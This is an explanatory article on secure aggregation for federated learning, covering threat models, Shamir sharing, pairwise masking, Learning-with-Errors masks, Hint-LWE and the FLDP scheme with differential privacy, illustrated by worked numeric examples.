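# Secure Aggregation Based on Learning with Errors: Post-Quantum Security and the Malicious Server

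## What does secure aggregation promise, and against whom?

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol in which a server learns the sum of many clients' vectors and nothing else about them. Its best-known use is federated learning, where the clients are phones or hospitals and the vectors are changes to a shared machine-learning model. In most practical protocols, each client hides its vector by adding a random-looking vector called a mask, and the server can remove the masks only from the total. One family of protocols makes its masks from Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem about noisy linear equations that cryptographers believe is hard even for a large quantum computer.

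### A round of federated learning

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the model's current weights. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is a gradient or a change in the weights. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the model. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023), which presents a secure aggregation system for repeated rounds, takes typical sizes from a survey of deployments: 100,000 to 10 million clients in total, 50 to 5,000 clients per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the production system that Google ran on Android phones. Its next-word predictor had about 1.4 million parameters and needed 3,000 rounds over five days, with data from 1.5 million users.

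The raw data never leave the phone, but the update is computed from them. Because the server knows the model and the training procedure, it can search for data that would have produced the update it received. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, warned that a user's latest update can reveal individual words the user typed. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, later reconstructed private text from one client's update to a language model. For networks whose first layer is fully connected, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of image batches of up to 128 pictures from a single update, without tampering with the model.

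Not every model leaks like this. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested search-based attacks on modern image classifiers and object detectors and judged reconstruction improbable, even from a single image. Their finding does not cover text, attackers who have learned what the data typically look like, or servers that alter the model. They also describe how uncertainty about leakage affected a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy regulator concluded that the weights might expose patient data, and the pilot was not extended.

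Secure aggregation makes much of this dispute moot, because the server can compute an average from the total of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. If clients hold different amounts of data, each multiplies its update by its number of examples and sends that number as one more entry. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples. The total can also leak training data. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered exact sentences from an aggregate over many clients.

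### One server in the middle

Phones generally cannot open connections to one another and have no built-in way to check one another's identity. Every message therefore passes through the server, including messages between clients. Clients encrypt and authenticate these end to end, so the server can fail to deliver them but cannot read them or change them unnoticed.

Phones can also drop out, which means that they stop responding after the server has selected them and before the protocol ends. In Google's system, a phone trained only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and its software aborted the job as soon as one of these conditions failed. Bonawitz and colleagues observed that 6% to 10% of phones dropped out on average, and the server typically selected 130% of the number it wanted. The server cannot wait indefinitely for a dropout, so after a timeout the round continues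 with the clients that have answered. These clients make up the participant list, the set whose vectors are to go into the sum. Only the server sees which messages arrived, so nobody else can tell a phone that lost its connection from one whose message the server discarded.

### Who might misbehave

An honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious server may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by falsely reporting who took part. Google's 2019 system used secure aggregation against honest-but-curious attackers, such as an intruder in the data centre who only reads the memory of the machines doing the addition. This does not protect against an operator who changes the server's code.

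Either kind of server may collude with clients. Papers model this as a single adversary who controls the server and up to a fixed fraction of the clients, and pools everything they see. In many newer protocols, a committee, which is a small group of clients or other parties, helps the server unmask the sum, and colluders inside the committee matter most. *Flamingo*, by Ma and colleagues, requires that the corrupt and dropout fractions of the committee add up to less than a third. In *Willow*, by Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024), the adversary may control any number of ordinary clients but only a minority of the committee.

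Limiting the number of colluding clients gives little protection if the server can invent clients. It could impersonate every other client to one victim, collect all the key material the victim sends out, and recover the victim's vector. The usual remedy is a public key infrastructure (PKI), a trusted way to learn which public key belongs to which party, so that clients can check who signed a message. A simpler option is to assume that the server behaves honestly while it relays the first keys, but this gives up some of the protection against a malicious server. Bonawitz and colleagues noted in 2017 that, with a PKI, the server's remaining power in their protocol is essentially the ability to lie to clients about who has dropped out.

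A PKI for millions of phones is hard to provide, and Willow needs one only among committee members. Ordinary clients need to know only the committee's public key. As a result, nothing limits the number of fake clients. If the adversary controls all clients but one, it can subtract its own vectors from the sum to get the remaining client's vector. No security proof rules this out, because the server is allowed to learn the sum.

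### What a proof of privacy compares

Cryptographers define "nothing else about them" precisely through simulation, which *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) ranks among the most fundamental notions in the field. The definition starts from an ideal party that nobody can corrupt. Each client privately gives this party a vector, and the party gives the server only the total. An ideal functionality is a precise description of what this party accepts and returns.

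The real protocol has no ideal party, and the server sees keys, ciphertexts and masked vectors. A proof of privacy gives an algorithm, called the simulator, that receives only what the ideal party would have given out and produces a fake record of everything the adversary sees. If no efficient test can distinguish the fake record from a real one, then anyone who knew the sum could have made up the messages, so the real messages carried no usable information beyond the sum.

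Suppose three clients hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Each pair of clients shares a random number, which the first client adds to its input and the second subtracts. Clients 1 and 2 share 30, clients 1 and 3 share 27, and clients 2 and 3 share 13. Client 1 sends 4 + 30 + 27 = 61, client 2 sends 7 − 30 + 13 = 90, and client 3 sends 2 − 27 − 13 = 62. The server adds these to get 213, which is 13 modulo 100, the correct total. A simulator given only this total can draw two numbers at random and choose the third so that all three add up to 13. Its triples have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, so the server learns only the total.

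No protocol in this setting can prevent a malicious server from claiming that some phones never answered, so the ideal functionality lets the adversary exclude honest clients. In Willow's version, the adversary chooses which honest clients to exclude, what inputs its own clients submit, and whether to abort, all before the server receives the sum. This is security with abort, meaning that privacy holds but a misbehaving party can stop the protocol from producing a result. The abort is "non-selective" because the adversary must decide before it sees the sum, so it cannot base the decision on the sum.

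Papers that claim privacy against a malicious server differ a good deal in how much their ideal party reveals, so the claim means little without knowing which sums that party permits. The 2017 protocol guarantees that the sum includes inputs from a minimum number of honest clients. Flamingo guarantees a similar minimum. Willow's functionality, as the June 2024 version states it, sets no minimum on the number of honest clients that remain. Ma and colleagues point out that a protocol published by Bell and colleagues in 2020 lets a malicious server learn several sums over separate groups of clients. With 5,000 clients, of whom a fifth drop out and a fifth collude, the server can learn two such sums.

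### Privacy, robustness and a correct result

Malicious-server privacy is the guarantee that a malicious server learns no more than a permitted sum. Robustness is the guarantee that an honest server gets a correct sum even if some clients misbehave. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition. Whatever the malicious clients do, the server's output must equal the sum of the inputs from honest clients that did not drop out, plus some choice of inputs for the malicious clients. A malicious client can then distort the result only by lying about its own vector. Input validation limits this distortion by requiring clients to prove that their hidden vectors are within allowed bounds.

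Much of the literature uses "robust" in a weaker sense. Bonawitz and colleagues described their 2017 protocol as robust because it tolerates honest phones that drop out, but it does not tolerate hostile ones. A single attacker-controlled client can send malformed messages that cause enough others to abort that the server gets no sum. Armadillo has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is robust against hostile clients, but its privacy proof assumes an honest-but-curious server. A reader who takes "robust" or "secure against malicious parties" at face value can easily credit either protocol with the other's guarantee.

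| Protocol | Server covered by the privacy claim | Effect of misbehaving clients or committee members |
|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues, 2017 | Malicious, given a PKI and an extra round | They can distort the sum or stop the run |
| Ma and colleagues, Flamingo | Malicious | They can stop the run in the main protocol |
| Bell-Clark and colleagues, Willow | Malicious, in one of two variants | A corrupt committee member can force an abort |
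| Ma and colleagues, Armadillo | Honest-but-curious | An honest server still gets a correct sum |

Correctness is a separate guarantee, which single-server schemes generally do not offer against a malicious server. The server is the only source of the final result, so a corrupt server can announce any result. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025), which describes a protocol for private statistics, defends the omission on the grounds that a company collecting statistics for its own business wants them to be right, while its customers mainly want privacy from the company. This argument is reasonable for a firm counting clicks, but weaker where other people rely on the published result, as clients do when they receive the new model.

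### Shamir secret sharing

Nearly all of these protocols use Shamir secret sharing to tolerate dropouts. It splits a secret number into n shares so that any t of them are enough to recover the secret, but t − 1 reveal nothing about it. The owner of the secret makes it the constant term of a polynomial of degree t − 1 over a finite field, chooses the other coefficients at random, and gives party i the polynomial's value at i.

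With t = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. For example, if the secret is 5 and the random slope is 3, the line is 5 + 3x, and parties 1, 2 and 3 receive the shares 8, 11 and 14, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Parties 1 and 3 can pool their shares, calculate the slope as (14 − 8)/2 = 3, and recover the secret as 8 − 3 = 5. Party 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 8 at x = 1. Exactly one slope fits each possible secret, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely.

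Parties can also add their shares of different secrets to get shares of the sum. Suppose a second client shares the secret 9 with the line 9 + 4x, so that the parties receive 13, 0 and 4. If each party adds its two shares, the results, 4, 11 and 1, lie on the line 14 + 7x. Any two parties can combine their results to recover 14, the sum of the secrets, without revealing 5 or 9. A committee that holds shares of many clients' short keys can use the same property to release only the sum of the keys. Packed sharing places k secrets at k points of one polynomial, so that each party needs only one share for all k secrets, but reconstruction requires k − 1 extra shares.

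### Pairwise masking, the protocol of 2017

The example with 4, 7 and 2 shows the core of the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, which most later work tries to improve. This bare form has two weaknesses. Each pair of clients would have to exchange a random vector as long as the model, and if one client drops out after the exchange, its masks no longer cancel and the total is useless.

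The protocol solves the first difficulty with short seeds. Each pair of clients agrees on a seed, and both expand it into a long vector with a pseudorandom generator (PRG), a function whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. To handle dropouts, each client splits the secret key used to derive its seeds into Shamir shares and sends one encrypted share to every other client through the server. If a client drops out, the remaining clients send the server their shares of its key, and the server reconstructs the leftover masks and removes them.

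This repair opens a new hole. Suppose that a client is only slow. The server declares it a dropout, collects the shares, rebuilds its masks, and then the client's masked vector arrives after all. The server can now read it. A malicious server could bring this about at will by lying about who has dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore added a second mask, which each client u draws from a seed bᵤ of its own and also splits into shares. Client u sends

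yᵤ = xᵤ + PRG(bᵤ) + Σ PRG(sᵤᵥ) − Σ PRG(sᵥᵤ)  (mod R),

where xᵤ is its vector, the first sum runs over the clients v that come after u in a fixed order, and the second over those that come before. For a client on the participant list the server may ask for shares of the private seed bᵤ, and for a dropout it may ask for shares of the secret key. An honest client never gives out both for the same client. In the version for a malicious server, clients also sign the participant list they have received, so that the server cannot tell different clients different stories.

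The threshold t determines how much collusion the protocol can withstand. Let n be the number of clients and c the number that collude with the server. For any one target, an honest client reveals only one kind of share, while a colluding client reveals both, so the server can gather at most n + c shares. It needs 2t shares to recover both masks, so the proof requires 2t > n + c. With 300 clients and t = 201, the protocol tolerates 99 colluders and 99 dropouts, and any sum the server learns includes inputs from at least 102 honest clients. If no client colludes, t = 151 is enough, and 149 clients may drop out.

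Dropouts slow the server down, because it has to regenerate the mask each missing client shared with every surviving client. In the single-threaded prototype, with 500 clients and vectors of 100,000 entries, the server needed about 2 seconds when nobody dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. By 2019 this overhead limited one secure aggregation at Google to hundreds of users, so Bonawitz and colleagues ran it separately in groups and added the group totals without protection.

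The seeds come from Diffie–Hellman key agreement. All clients know a number g in a suitable mathematical group. One client picks a secret a and publishes gᵃ, another picks b and publishes gᵇ, and each raises the other's public value to its own secret, so both arrive at gᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper sees only gᵃ and gᵇ, and no efficient way to compute gᵃᵇ from them on an ordinary computer is known. Recovering a or b from these values is the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's algorithm would solve efficiently on a large quantum computer. The 2017 protocol depends on such keys twice, for the pairwise seeds and for encrypting the Shamir shares that clients send each other through the server. The sharing itself relies on no computational assumption and would stay secure, but anyone who had recorded the encrypted shares could use a quantum computer to read them.

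## How does Learning with Errors hide a vector and still allow a sum?

The server in the 2017 protocol has to regenerate masks one at a time, because an ordinary pseudorandom generator's outputs for two seeds have no useful relation to its output for the sum of the seeds. When masks are made from Learning with Errors, the sum of several clients' masks is the mask for the sum of their keys, apart from a little noise. A server that learns only the sum of the keys can therefore unmask the sum of the vectors.

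### Linear equations with noise

Suppose a client has a secret number s and publishes 7s modulo 1000. If the published number is 84, anyone can multiply it by 143 to recover s = 12, because 7 × 143 = 1001, which is 1 modulo 1000. If the client adds an error of 1 and publishes 85 instead, the same calculation gives 155, which is far from 12. An attacker with a few such equations can still try all 1000 values of a single unknown, but not all combinations of several hundred unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, also fails because multiplying and adding the equations makes the small errors grow until they hide the answer.

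LWE is the general form of this puzzle. The secret s is a vector of d numbers modulo a fixed integer q. A sample consists of a random public vector **a** and the number **a**·s + e modulo q, where **a**·s is the dot product and e is a small random error, usually from a discrete Gaussian (a bell curve over the whole numbers). Stacking L samples gives a public matrix A with L rows and d columns, and a vector b = As + e. In the search version, the attacker must find s from A and b. In the decision version, the attacker only has to distinguish b from a vector of L uniformly random numbers. Regev, who introduced LWE in 2005, proved that the decision version is at least as hard as the search version when q is a prime of moderate size.

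The decision version lets a client use b as a mask. Adding uniformly random numbers modulo q to a vector hides it completely, so if no efficient attacker can tell b from such numbers, adding b hides the vector from every efficient attacker. The mask has L entries, one for each entry of the vector, but the masking key s has only d. In *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Stevens, Skalka and colleagues (2021) typically need a d of at most 800. They choose it with a public estimator of how many steps known attacks would take. They aim for at least 128 bits of security, which means that the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps or more.

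### Adding ciphertexts adds keys and messages

If clients simply added these masks to their vectors, the errors would remain in the total. Most schemes avoid this by scaling the input up so that it stands clear of the noise. A client with input x sends

y = As + e + Δx  (mod q),

where the entries of x lie between 0 and p − 1, and Δ is q/p rounded down. This is a form of Regev's encryption scheme. Anyone who knows s can subtract As, which leaves Δx + e, then round each entry to the nearest multiple of Δ and divide by Δ. The result is correct as long as every error is smaller than Δ/2 in absolute value.

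Adding two ciphertexts made with the same matrix gives

y₁ + y₂ = A(s₁ + s₂) + (e₁ + e₂) + Δ(x₁ + x₂).

The right-hand side has the form of a single ciphertext that encrypts x₁ + x₂ under the key s₁ + s₂, with error e₁ + e₂. The same holds for any number of clients, as long as the summed error stays below Δ/2 and the summed input stays below p in every entry. An input sum that reaches p wraps around to zero.

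In a small example, the modulus is 1000, Δ = 100 and A = (7, 13), so each key is a single number and each vector has two entries.

| Client | Key | Error | Input | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | (185, 355) |
| 2 | 45 | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (317, 885) |
| 3 | 80 | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | (759, 141) |
| Sum modulo 1000 | 137 | (2, 0) | (3, 6) | (261, 381) |

Client 1's first entry, for instance, is 7 × 12 + 1 + 100 × 1 = 185. The server adds the three ciphertexts and gets (261, 381). Given the key sum, 137, it calculates 7 × 137 = 959 and 13 × 137 = 1781, which is 781 modulo 1000. Subtracting these modulo 1000 leaves (302, 600), which rounds to (300, 600) and decodes to (3, 6), the correct total. The extra 2 in the first entry is the summed error, which would have to reach 50 before it could change the decoded total. If no single error exceeds 2, the summed error stays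 below 50 with up to 24 clients. The inputs set a tighter limit here, because p is 10 and a total of 10 would decode as 0.

Real systems use a much larger modulus to leave room for both. Willow, by Bell-Clark and colleagues, uses a 91-bit modulus for 1,000 clients with vectors of 100,000 entries. A Willow client multiplies the error, instead of the message, by a number t, and the server removes the error by taking the remainder modulo t. Stevens and colleagues scale neither and leave the summed error in the result, where it serves as privacy noise.

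### One matrix for every client

All clients must use the same A, or their masks would not combine into a mask for the summed key. Sharing A does not weaken security. The attacker in the definition of LWE already knows A, and anyone who knows A can choose keys and errors and produce any number of ciphertexts, so seeing other clients' ciphertexts does not help an attacker learn about client 1. In a proof, one can replace the clients' masks with random vectors one client at a time, and no efficient attacker can detect any of the replacements. As Ma and colleagues note, this works for as many messages as a practical system will ever send, provided the sender draws a new key and new errors independently for each one.

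If client 1 reused the key 12 with the same matrix in the next round, even with new errors, the server could subtract one ciphertext from the other. The mask would cancel, leaving Δ times the change in the client's input, plus a few units of noise.

A should also come from a source nobody can rig. In Armadillo, a trusted party publishes one short random string, and clients expand that string and the round number into a new matrix for each round. Even extensive analysis of one matrix therefore does not help an attacker against the keys of other rounds. Clients can also compute As + e before they finish training, since the mask does not depend on the input. In *TAPAS*, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026) suggest deriving A by hashing public values that include the current model's weights. If the server sent different models to different clients, the clients would derive different matrices,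 and the key sum would no longer unmask their total.

### Polynomials and rounding

With 100,000 rows and 800 columns, A has 80 million entries, and each client must multiply its key by all of them. Ring-LWE (RLWE) reduces the work by replacing vectors with polynomials. A key k is a polynomial with N coefficients, where N is a power of two, the public value a is another, and the mask is a·k + e. When the multiplication produces X to the power N, the client replaces it with −1, so the product again has N coefficients. For N = 2,

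(a₀ + a₁X)(k₀ + k₁X) = (a₀k₀ − a₁k₁) + (a₀k₁ + a₁k₀)X.

Written as a matrix, this public value has the rows (a₀, −a₁) and (a₁, a₀), so both rows contain the same two numbers, apart from a sign. In general, one random polynomial replaces an N × N matrix, and fast algorithms exist for multiplying polynomials. If a vector has more than N entries, the client uses the same key with further public polynomials. However, the repeated pattern gives attackers algebraic structure that a random matrix lacks. Module-LWE (MLWE) lies between using a single polynomial and using a random matrix of numbers, since it uses small matrices of polynomials.

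Learning with Rounding (LWR) keeps the random matrix but drops the random error. The client computes As modulo q and rounds the result to a smaller modulus p, which discards the low digits that the error would have obscured. The mask is therefore a fixed function of A and s. In the toy setting with q = 1000 and p = 10, the client divides by 100 and rounds. The keys 12 and 80 give 84 and 560, which round to 1 and 6 and add up to 7, but the key sum 92 gives 644, which rounds to 6. Rounded masks thus add up only approximately. Adding two can shift an entry by 1, and adding n can shift it by up to n − 1. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) recall in *LERNA* that LWR is provably hard if LWE is, but the proof requires q to be far larger than p. Their implementation has a p of 142 to 145 bits and a q that is 254 bits longer.

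### A short sum in place of a long one

Schemes in this family work in two steps. First, the clients send their long ciphertexts to the server, which adds them. Then a much smaller protocol gives the server the information, usually the sum of the masking keys, that it needs to remove the summed mask. Ma and colleagues call these steps the outer and inner aggregation.

Willow's parameters show how much this saves. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries, each client's masked vector takes 379 kilobytes, and the separate encryption of its key takes 61 kilobytes. With 10 million entries, the masked vector grows to 33.5 megabytes, but the encrypted key grows to only 246 kilobytes. Only the server has to process the masked vectors, so phones or a second company with modest hardware can handle the keys. In TAPAS, each client sends its masked vector to one server and its key to a second server, which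 adds the keys and sends the total to the first. Privacy then depends on the two servers not pooling the data they receive from clients.

Dropouts are also easier to handle than under pairwise masking. Each mask involves only one client, so if a phone fails before sending its ciphertext, the server leaves that phone out and requests the sum of the other clients' keys.

This convenience makes privacy depend almost entirely on the inner step. The server holds every ciphertext, so the key sum it obtains determines which clients' vectors it can add up and read. If that sum included only one client's key, the server could read that client's vector. The main design decision is therefore who computes the key sum and which clients it includes.

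### Where the key sum comes from

Private stream aggregation, an older technique for repeated statistics such as meter readings, begins with a setup stage that gives each client a key and gives the server the sum of all the keys. In every period, the clients derive a new public value, use it with their keys to mask their readings, and send one message each. Valovich (2017) and Ernst and Koch (2021) built versions of it from key-homomorphic functions, whose outputs for different keys add up as LWE masks do.

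This scheme works only if every client takes part. If client 2 in the example drops out, the server has only the ciphertexts of clients 1 and 3, which sum to (944, 496), and a key sum that still includes client 2's key. Subtracting (959, 781) leaves (985, 715), which decodes to (0, 7), although the two clients' inputs sum to (3, 3). At the dropout rates that Google observed, almost no round with hundreds of phones would produce a usable result. However, requiring every client also helps protect against a malicious server, because a server with one fixed key sum cannot pick a smaller group of clients to decode. Later schemes tolerate dropouts by computing a new key sum for the clients that remain, so they need another way to control which clients are included.

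In *SASH* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), each client masks its update with an LWR mask made from a fresh random key. The clients and the server then compute the sum of the keys by running the 2017 secure aggregation protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, or a more efficient successor, on the keys. They still have to regenerate pairwise masks, which is computationally intensive, but these masks are only as long as the key. In the paper's experiments, this made aggregation up to 20 times as efficient as the baseline.

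SASH has the same limits as whatever protocol adds the keys, including its extra rounds and its tolerance for dropouts and collusion. Liu and colleagues prove privacy only against honest-but-curious parties, and they suggest adding authentication or correctness checks if participants may be malicious. Rounding can also shift each entry of the total by up to the number of clients minus one. Liu and colleagues consider this error negligible because the sum of many quantized updates covers a far larger range.

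LERNA, by Li and colleagues, does not give the server the key sum. During setup, each client splits one long-lived key into shares and sends them to the members of a committee. In each round, all clients derive a new random matrix by hashing the session and round number, and send their inputs under LWR masks. The server tells the committee which clients have answered. Each committee member adds up its shares of those clients' keys, uses the total as a key to compute an "empty mask" that contains no message, adds large random noise and sends the result. Because the masks are additive, the server can combine the empty masks as it would combine shares. This gives it the mask for the key sum, which it subtracts from the sum of the masked inputs.

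Clients can reuse their keys if the server never learns the sum of the keys. Suppose the server learned in one round that the three keys in the example sum to 137, and in the next round, with client 3 absent, that the other two sum to 57. It could subtract to get client 3's key, 80. Schemes that reveal key sums therefore need a new key from every client in every round. In LERNA, clients share their keys once, and those not on the committee then send a single message per round.

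Rounding errors complicate this. To recover a Shamir secret, the shares are multiplied by certain constants and the products are added. For parties 1 and 3 in the earlier example, the constants are 10 and 8 modulo 17. Multiplying rounded masks by these constants would also multiply their rounding errors. Li and colleagues therefore use a different sharing method, whose constants are only −1, 0 and 1, and scale the inputs so that rounding removes the remaining error. Unlike SASH, LERNA returns the exact sum.

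The new sharing method needs a large committee, which has 16,384 members in the implementation. Every client must send each member one share of a key. A share contains 2,048 numbers of about 400 bits each, or roughly 100 kilobytes in total. In tests with 20,000 clients, setup required 2.00 gigabytes of communication per client and 4.44 gigabytes per committee member. An ordinary client used only 0.18 megabytes in a later round with 10,000-entry vectors, so its setup used as much data as about 11,000 such rounds. Committee members must also send replies as long as the model, and their traffic per round rose from 0.37 to 1.82 megabytes when the vectors grew from 10,000 to 50,000 entries.

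Li and colleagues recommend LERNA for fairly powerful devices that report repeatedly, such as payment terminals, medical scanners and weather stations. Bell-Clark and colleagues note that its setup is too demanding for phones that join once and may never return. Their own protocol goes back to revealing the key sum and using each key once.

### What the key sum gives away

In a scheme that reveals the key sum, the server has more information than the LWE problem gives an attacker. In the example, it knows that the keys sum to 137 and that the errors sum to (2, 0), the difference between (302, 600) and (300, 600). For client 1, it therefore has the ciphertext, the key plus an unknown number, and the errors plus some unknown errors. The ordinary LWE assumption covers only attackers who have just A and b, so it does not settle whether client 1's vector is still safe.

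The Hint-LWE assumption covers this case. The attacker receives A, b and two hints, s + r and e + f, where r and f are fresh random vectors drawn the same way as s and e. The task is still to tell whether b is As + e or uniformly random. In secure aggregation, the other honest clients' keys and errors serve as r and f. If every other client colludes with the server, there is no r or f, and the server can calculate 137 − 45 − 80 = 12. But the permitted sum then already reveals client 1's input.

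A hint of this kind removes only some of the secret's randomness. Suppose that s and r are independent draws from the same bell curve and the attacker learns their sum, z. The attacker's best estimate of s is z/2, but s still follows a bell curve around that value, narrower than the original by a factor of √2. The attacker still faces an LWE problem, though one with somewhat less randomness, and a designer can compensate by starting with wider distributions.

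Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved a precise version of this in *Toward Practical Lattice-based Proof of Knowledge from Hint-MLWE*. They were looking for more efficient zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why, and they observed that many protocols stay secure even if some information about their randomness leaks. In the form that Bell-Clark and colleagues use, the theorem is that if RLWE is hard with Gaussians of width σ, then Hint-RLWE is hard with width 2σ, provided that σ is not too small. The proof is a reduction, which turns any efficient attack on the problem with hints into one on the problem without them. The converse is immediate, since an attacker can always ignore a hint. A scheme that reveals sums of its keys therefore needs somewhat more noise, but no new assumption about lattices.

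Several later schemes use this. TAPAS assumes Hint-LWE for its two-server protocol, and *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (2024) uses the module version with several hints, because its server sees more than one combination of the keys. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024) require the mask generators in *OPA* to withstand the same kind of leak. They found that one of their constructions, which uses a different kind of algebraic group instead of lattices, could not do so, because its keys are integers without a modulus and a sum of two keys reveals roughly how large each can be.

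What a sum leaks also affects how lattice schemes choose their keys. ACORN, a protocol with input validation that Bell and colleagues published in 2023, draws each coefficient of the key uniformly from all the values modulo q. A sum of such keys reveals nothing about any one of them, because adding a uniformly random number modulo q hides whatever it is added to. The errors must stay small for decoding to work, so their sum still leaks a little, which is why ACORN needs Hint-RLWE. Willow draws its keys from a narrow Gaussian, so the key sum leaks as well. If the coefficients were limited to the range from −3 to 3 and two of them summed to 6, both would have to be 3. Bell-Clark and colleagues used the theorem of Kim and colleagues to show that Willow can tolerate this leak too.

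Small keys are useful because clients must also encrypt and send their keys. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries, Willow masks the vectors modulo a 91-bit number but encrypts the keys modulo a 60-bit one. A uniformly random key would have coefficients of up to 91 bits, too large for the 60-bit modulus. Bell-Clark and colleagues report that small keys reduce communication by up to 50% compared with uniform ones.

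## How does the FLDP scheme work, and what does it claim against a malicious server?

FLDP, which Stevens and colleagues released in 2021, uses LWE masks in a complete protocol for training a model. The clients add up their masking keys among themselves, and the LWE errors left in the total of their updates help protect individuals from anyone who studies that total or the finished model.

### Differential privacy

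Even a sum over many clients can reveal something about one of them. Differential privacy limits how much. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one person's data can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. ε is called the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The factor is about 7.4 when ε = 2 and about 1.1 when ε = 0.1.

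FLDP achieves this by having each client clip its gradient and add noise. A client whose gradient is longer than a fixed limit C scales it down to length C, so that no client can shift the sum by more than C. Each client then adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²/b, where b is the number of clients in the batch. The total noise in the sum has variance σ², the same as if a trusted server had added it.

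One client's noise is far too weak to protect that client alone. With 100 clients, its standard deviation is a tenth of the total's. The guarantee therefore holds only if secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing any individual client's noisy gradient. Under the alternative, local differential privacy, every client adds the full amount of noise and needs to trust nobody. The noise in the sum of 100 clients' gradients would then be ten times as large, and Stevens and colleagues consider this approach too noisy for training deep networks.

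Malicious clients can weaken the guarantee by adding no noise. If half of them do so, the variance in the sum falls from σ² to σ²/2. Stevens and colleagues measure leakage with Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes it easy to add up the leakage of many training steps. The bound on leakage after E passes over the data doubles, from EC²α/(2σ²) to EC²α/σ², where α is a parameter of the definition. The effect on ε is smaller: by the conversion formula that Sedimo and colleagues use, with δ = 10⁻⁵, doubling the bound can raise ε from about 2.2 to about 3.2. FLDP provides only the weaker guarantee. In Distributed HDMM, Sedimo and colleagues make every client add more noise to compensate for corrupt ones. If up to half the clients may be corrupt, each client doubles the variance of its noise.

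### The masking protocol, round by round

All clients hold the same public matrix A, and the protocol has four rounds.

1. Each client i draws a key sᵢ and an error vector eᵢ from the same narrow bell curve. It adds the mask Asᵢ + eᵢ to its vector vᵢ and sends the result, hᵢ, to the server.
2. The server collects the masked vectors that arrive. **It then sends each client the set of clients whose masked vectors it has received**, which the paper calls U₁.
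3. The clients run a smaller secure aggregation protocol on the keys of the clients in U₁. This gives them the key sum s and a second set, U₂, of the clients that took part in this step. They send both to the server.
4. The server adds the masked vectors of the clients in U₂ and subtracts As.

The second set is necessary because a phone may send its masked vector in round 1 and lose its connection before round 3. Its key is then missing from s, so the server must leave out that phone's vector too.

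The server gets the sum of the vectors plus the sum of the errors. In the earlier three-client example, the inputs sum to (3, 6) and the errors sum to (2, 0). An FLDP server would get (5, 6), because FLDP does not scale the inputs up to separate them from the noise.

In Round 2, the clients learn U₁ only from the server, so this is a case of server-declared participation. In the protocol as written, they do not sign the set or compare the copies they receive. Li and colleagues, and Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, report that the 2017 protocol and several later ones add at least one round for this purpose. The omission matters because U₁ determines whose keys go into s.

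### Adding up the keys

Round 3 could use any secure aggregation protocol. Stevens and colleagues provide one called Secure Vector Addition, which is based on packed Shamir sharing. Each client splits its key into blocks of p numbers and sends every other client one packed share per block. It then adds the shares it received for each block and broadcasts the totals, which are shares of the key sum s.

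One of the paper's configurations has 478 clients and keys of 710 numbers. With blocks of 100, a client would send each of the others 8 numbers instead of 710, but the protocol would tolerate fewer dropouts. A polynomial that hides 100 secrets from 238 colluding clients, just under half of the total, must have degree 337. Reconstruction then takes 338 shares, so the protocol can lose at most 140 of the 478 clients.

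A client that broadcasts a wrong total can spoil the key sum for everyone. To catch this, Stevens and colleagues adapt a verifiable form of secret sharing that Benaloh published in the 1980s. If t shares are enough to reconstruct a secret, each client reconstructs it once from t shares and again from those shares plus one more. The client accepts if the two results agree and aborts otherwise.

In the earlier Shamir example, three parties held 4, 11 and 1 as shares of the secret 14 modulo 17, and any two shares were enough to recover it. If party 3 reports 2 instead of 1, the shares from parties 1 and 2 still give 14, but all three together give 15, so the check fails. The check requires no extra messages, because the clients already broadcast all their totals. It does require one more share, which lowers the number of dropouts the protocol can tolerate from 140 to 139 in the example with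 478 clients.

The check tests only whether the totals fit one polynomial of the right degree. Honest totals fit whenever everyone has added the shares of the same clients, whichever clients those are, so passing the check is no evidence that the right clients are in the sum.

### How much of the noise comes from LWE?

The errors left in the total are a sum of discrete Gaussians, which is the kind of noise that differential privacy needs. This sum is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, so Stevens and colleagues use a bound by Kairouz and colleagues. The bound's correction term is negligible at FLDP's precision.

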